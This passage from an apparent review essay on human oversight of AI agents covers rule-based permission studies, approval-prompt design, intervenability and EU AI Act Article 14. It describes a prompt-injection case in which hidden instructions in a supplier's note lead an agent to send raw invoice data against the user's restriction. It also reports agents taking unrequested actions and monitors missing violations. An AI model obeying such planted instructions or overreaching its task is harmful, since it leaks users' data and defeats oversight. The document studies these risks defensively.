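People who wrote their own rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions. After adjustment, their blocking rate was 20 percentage points lower than that of people asked to approve each action (95% interval 8 to 32). The difference from the AI-review group was smaller and was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. People who wrote rules saw fewer prompts than those asked to approve each action, but the estimate of total time saved was too uncertain to show that rules were faster overall.

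The rules did little because most of them postponed the decision. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules and, when asked, approved two thirds of the unrequested actions. People who had to approve everything accepted 40% of the same actions. Yan's data can't explain the difference, but people who had set rules may have felt that any action they were asked about had already met those rules.

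The decisive rules worked as intended. Both actions that read private information were unrequested, so "never" would have blocked them without stopping any useful work. Only 10 of the 35 people in this group chose it. If all 35 had, the group would have blocked 54% of unrequested actions instead of 40%, about as many as the group with the AI reviewer did. But nobody knew beforehand what would come up that day, and someone who occasionally wants the assistant to check a bank balance has good reason to avoid "never".

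Participants in all three groups reported high control, with no reliable difference between groups, even though one group had the weakest protection. If control means keeping the agent within its task, that group had an illusion of control.

Yan counts an action as overreach if the task did not call for it, even if the person wanted it. That definition is open to dispute. All 31 people whose rules referred the question to them let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, and many may have been glad it offered. Nobody's money or messages were at stake, and the session took about 11 minutes. Recruitment was also uneven, because Yan added people to the rules group after random assignment had ended. Excluding them did not change the main result, but left only 16 people in that group.

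Rules also need software that can identify what each tool does. Yan built a classifier that sorts tools by their likely consequences, and in a simulated test of "never" rules, 14% of the tools that a rule should have blocked got through. Participants in the experiment used a system with fixed, checked categories, so a real system could do worse.

### Prompts that state the consequence

Hossain and colleagues worked on the approval prompt. They point out that an action can look harmless while completing something the user has forbidden. In their example, a user asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note cause the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a report, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name are all fine, so the reviewer can see the problem only by knowing what went into the file several steps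 earlier.

Their prompt quotes the user's original restriction, shows the exact action and states the combined effect, which is that sending the attachment would give the auditor material from the raw invoice rows. It links this statement to the recorded steps behind it and leaves the judgement to the reviewer. The prompt is meant to improve understanding, the second condition of actual control.

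They tested it with 80 volunteers, who each made 12 decisions with one of four prompts. Half the requests were unsafe. The third and fourth prompts contained the same facts, so comparing them isolates the effect of organising those facts.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55% | 92% | 16 s |
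| The exact action | 43% | 90% | 23 s |
| The exact action, the restriction and a full log | 33% | 88% | 39 s |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24% | 86% | 33 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers the information. Also stating the consequence was associated with a further drop in unsafe approvals, but the estimate is uncertain. The adjusted difference between the last two prompts was 7.9 percentage points in favour of the new one, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. When the violation depended on a chain of steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each prompt, perhaps because one sentence is too short to explain the chain.

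Better prompts took longer to read. At the median pace, 100 decisions would take about 27 minutes with the short description and 55 minutes with the stated consequence. Reviewers who face hundreds of requests, nearly all of them harmless, might not keep reading that carefully. Half the trials in the study had unsafe requests, so it did not test what happens when they are rare. Reviewers would probably miss more of them, because people tend to overlook things that seldom appear (the prevalence effect).

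The volunteers also saw only correct statements, but in practice a monitoring program has to work out the consequence by tracking which data went into which file. In a separate test, Hossain and colleagues' monitor flagged 107 of 120 violations. When it blocked actions without human involvement, successful attacks against one agent fell from 52 of 120 to 6, and completed legitimate tasks fell from 104 to 100. When the monitor could see only part of what the agent did, it caught 51 of the 80 violations that built up over several steps, down from 69.

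The prompt would probably look reassuring when it misses a violation, much like an uncertainty display in a car that has not detected its own problem. Hossain and colleagues recognise this risk and say the next study should show people deliberately wrong or incomplete statements, which would serve as planted events to test the safeguard itself.

### Intervenability

An operator who notices and understands a problem may still hesitate to act if the only option is to shut the whole system down, because a shutdown is itself disruptive. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, argues for an option between watching and shutting down. Intervenability is the requirement that people can make temporary, effective changes to an automated process while it runs, after which the automation resumes.

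Herrmann's main example is a car that parks itself. A driver who sees small children approaching can pause the car until they have passed. If the car is about to roll onto the soil around a tree, she can steer for a moment and then hand back control. She could also tell the car to keep further from obstacles during this one manoeuvre. Pausing requires the least thought, taking over requires more, and changing a setting requires the most.

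The same idea applies to decisions. If an AI system recommends replacing a factory pump, the plant's operator can reject the recommendation, or raise the threshold for an alarm and see which earlier warnings would still have appeared. She can also leave the pump running, with a spare ready, to see whether it fails as predicted. Such experiments would give her some of the evidence she doesn't get when she follows the system and nothing goes wrong, because she finds out what happens when she doesn't follow it.

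Herrmann says that to support this, an interface has to show the relevant part of the process, suggest the available interventions, and let people start, finish and undo them quickly. An intervention should also end automatically after a set time or event, so that people don't have to remember to switch back.

This last requirement solves one problem but could surprise operators, because the system returns to automatic control without their commanding it at that moment. Herrmann expects users to notice the change clearly, but the director who ordered the Patriot launchers off standby did not expect one of them to fire. A safe design would have to announce the change and state what the system is about to do.

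Herrmann's chapter develops a concept and does not measure whether such interfaces prevent harm. Herrmann also argues that interventions should be exceptional, because a system that needs constant correction should be replaced or set up differently. That is reasonable, but it means operators have to perform well at something they rarely do, which is the irony Bainbridge described. They would need to rehearse their interventions, and planted events are one way to ensure that they do.

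### What the law asks for

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will soon require developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and safety components of critical infrastructure. As far as is appropriate, overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, detect anomalies, interpret its output correctly, override or disregard that output, and halt the system safely with a stop button or similar control. Developers must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias.

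These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that the Act lists by use, such as hiring software, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery.

Article 14 covers noticing, understanding and having a control that works, but it includes little about time, sets no detection rate and requires no test. A company could give its overseer a clear manual, a warning about automation bias and a working stop button, and still not know whether she catches one failure in ten or nine in ten.

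Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define the effectiveness of oversight as how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, a standard that could be tested. They also distinguish three increasingly demanding goals: the overseer can take over when the system fails, the overseer can detect and correct the system's errors, or the two together can outperform either one alone. An organisation that states which goal it expects its overseers to meet has at least specified what a test should measure.

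Measuring harm in this way can give a very different result from counting caught errors. In a hypothetical example, an AI system makes 40 harmful errors in 1,000 decisions. The overseer corrects 25 of them but also overrules ten correct decisions. She has caught 62.5% of the errors, but harmful decisions have fallen only from 40 to 25 (15 missed errors plus ten wrong overrides), or by 37.5%. Serious harm is usually too rare to count directly, so an organisation would have to estimate both figures with planted errors and correct decisions.

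Tests would also have to reproduce the overseer's real working conditions. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) uses four requirements for an overseer from Sterz and colleagues. A stop button meets only the first, the power to change the outcome. The overseer also needs enough knowledge to see when she should change it, control over her own behaviour (she should not be exhausted, for example), and the motivation to do the job properly.

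In workshops, Faas and colleagues asked computer scientists and psychologists to check an AI system's grading of student answers. Each person had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every one and found this frustrating and ineffective. They preferred to concentrate on borderline cases and on the kinds of mistake they expected the system to make. The workshops did not measure how many grading errors anyone caught, so they can't show which approach is better. Planting known errors in the grades would have made it possible to compare the two approaches and test whether 15 seconds is enough.
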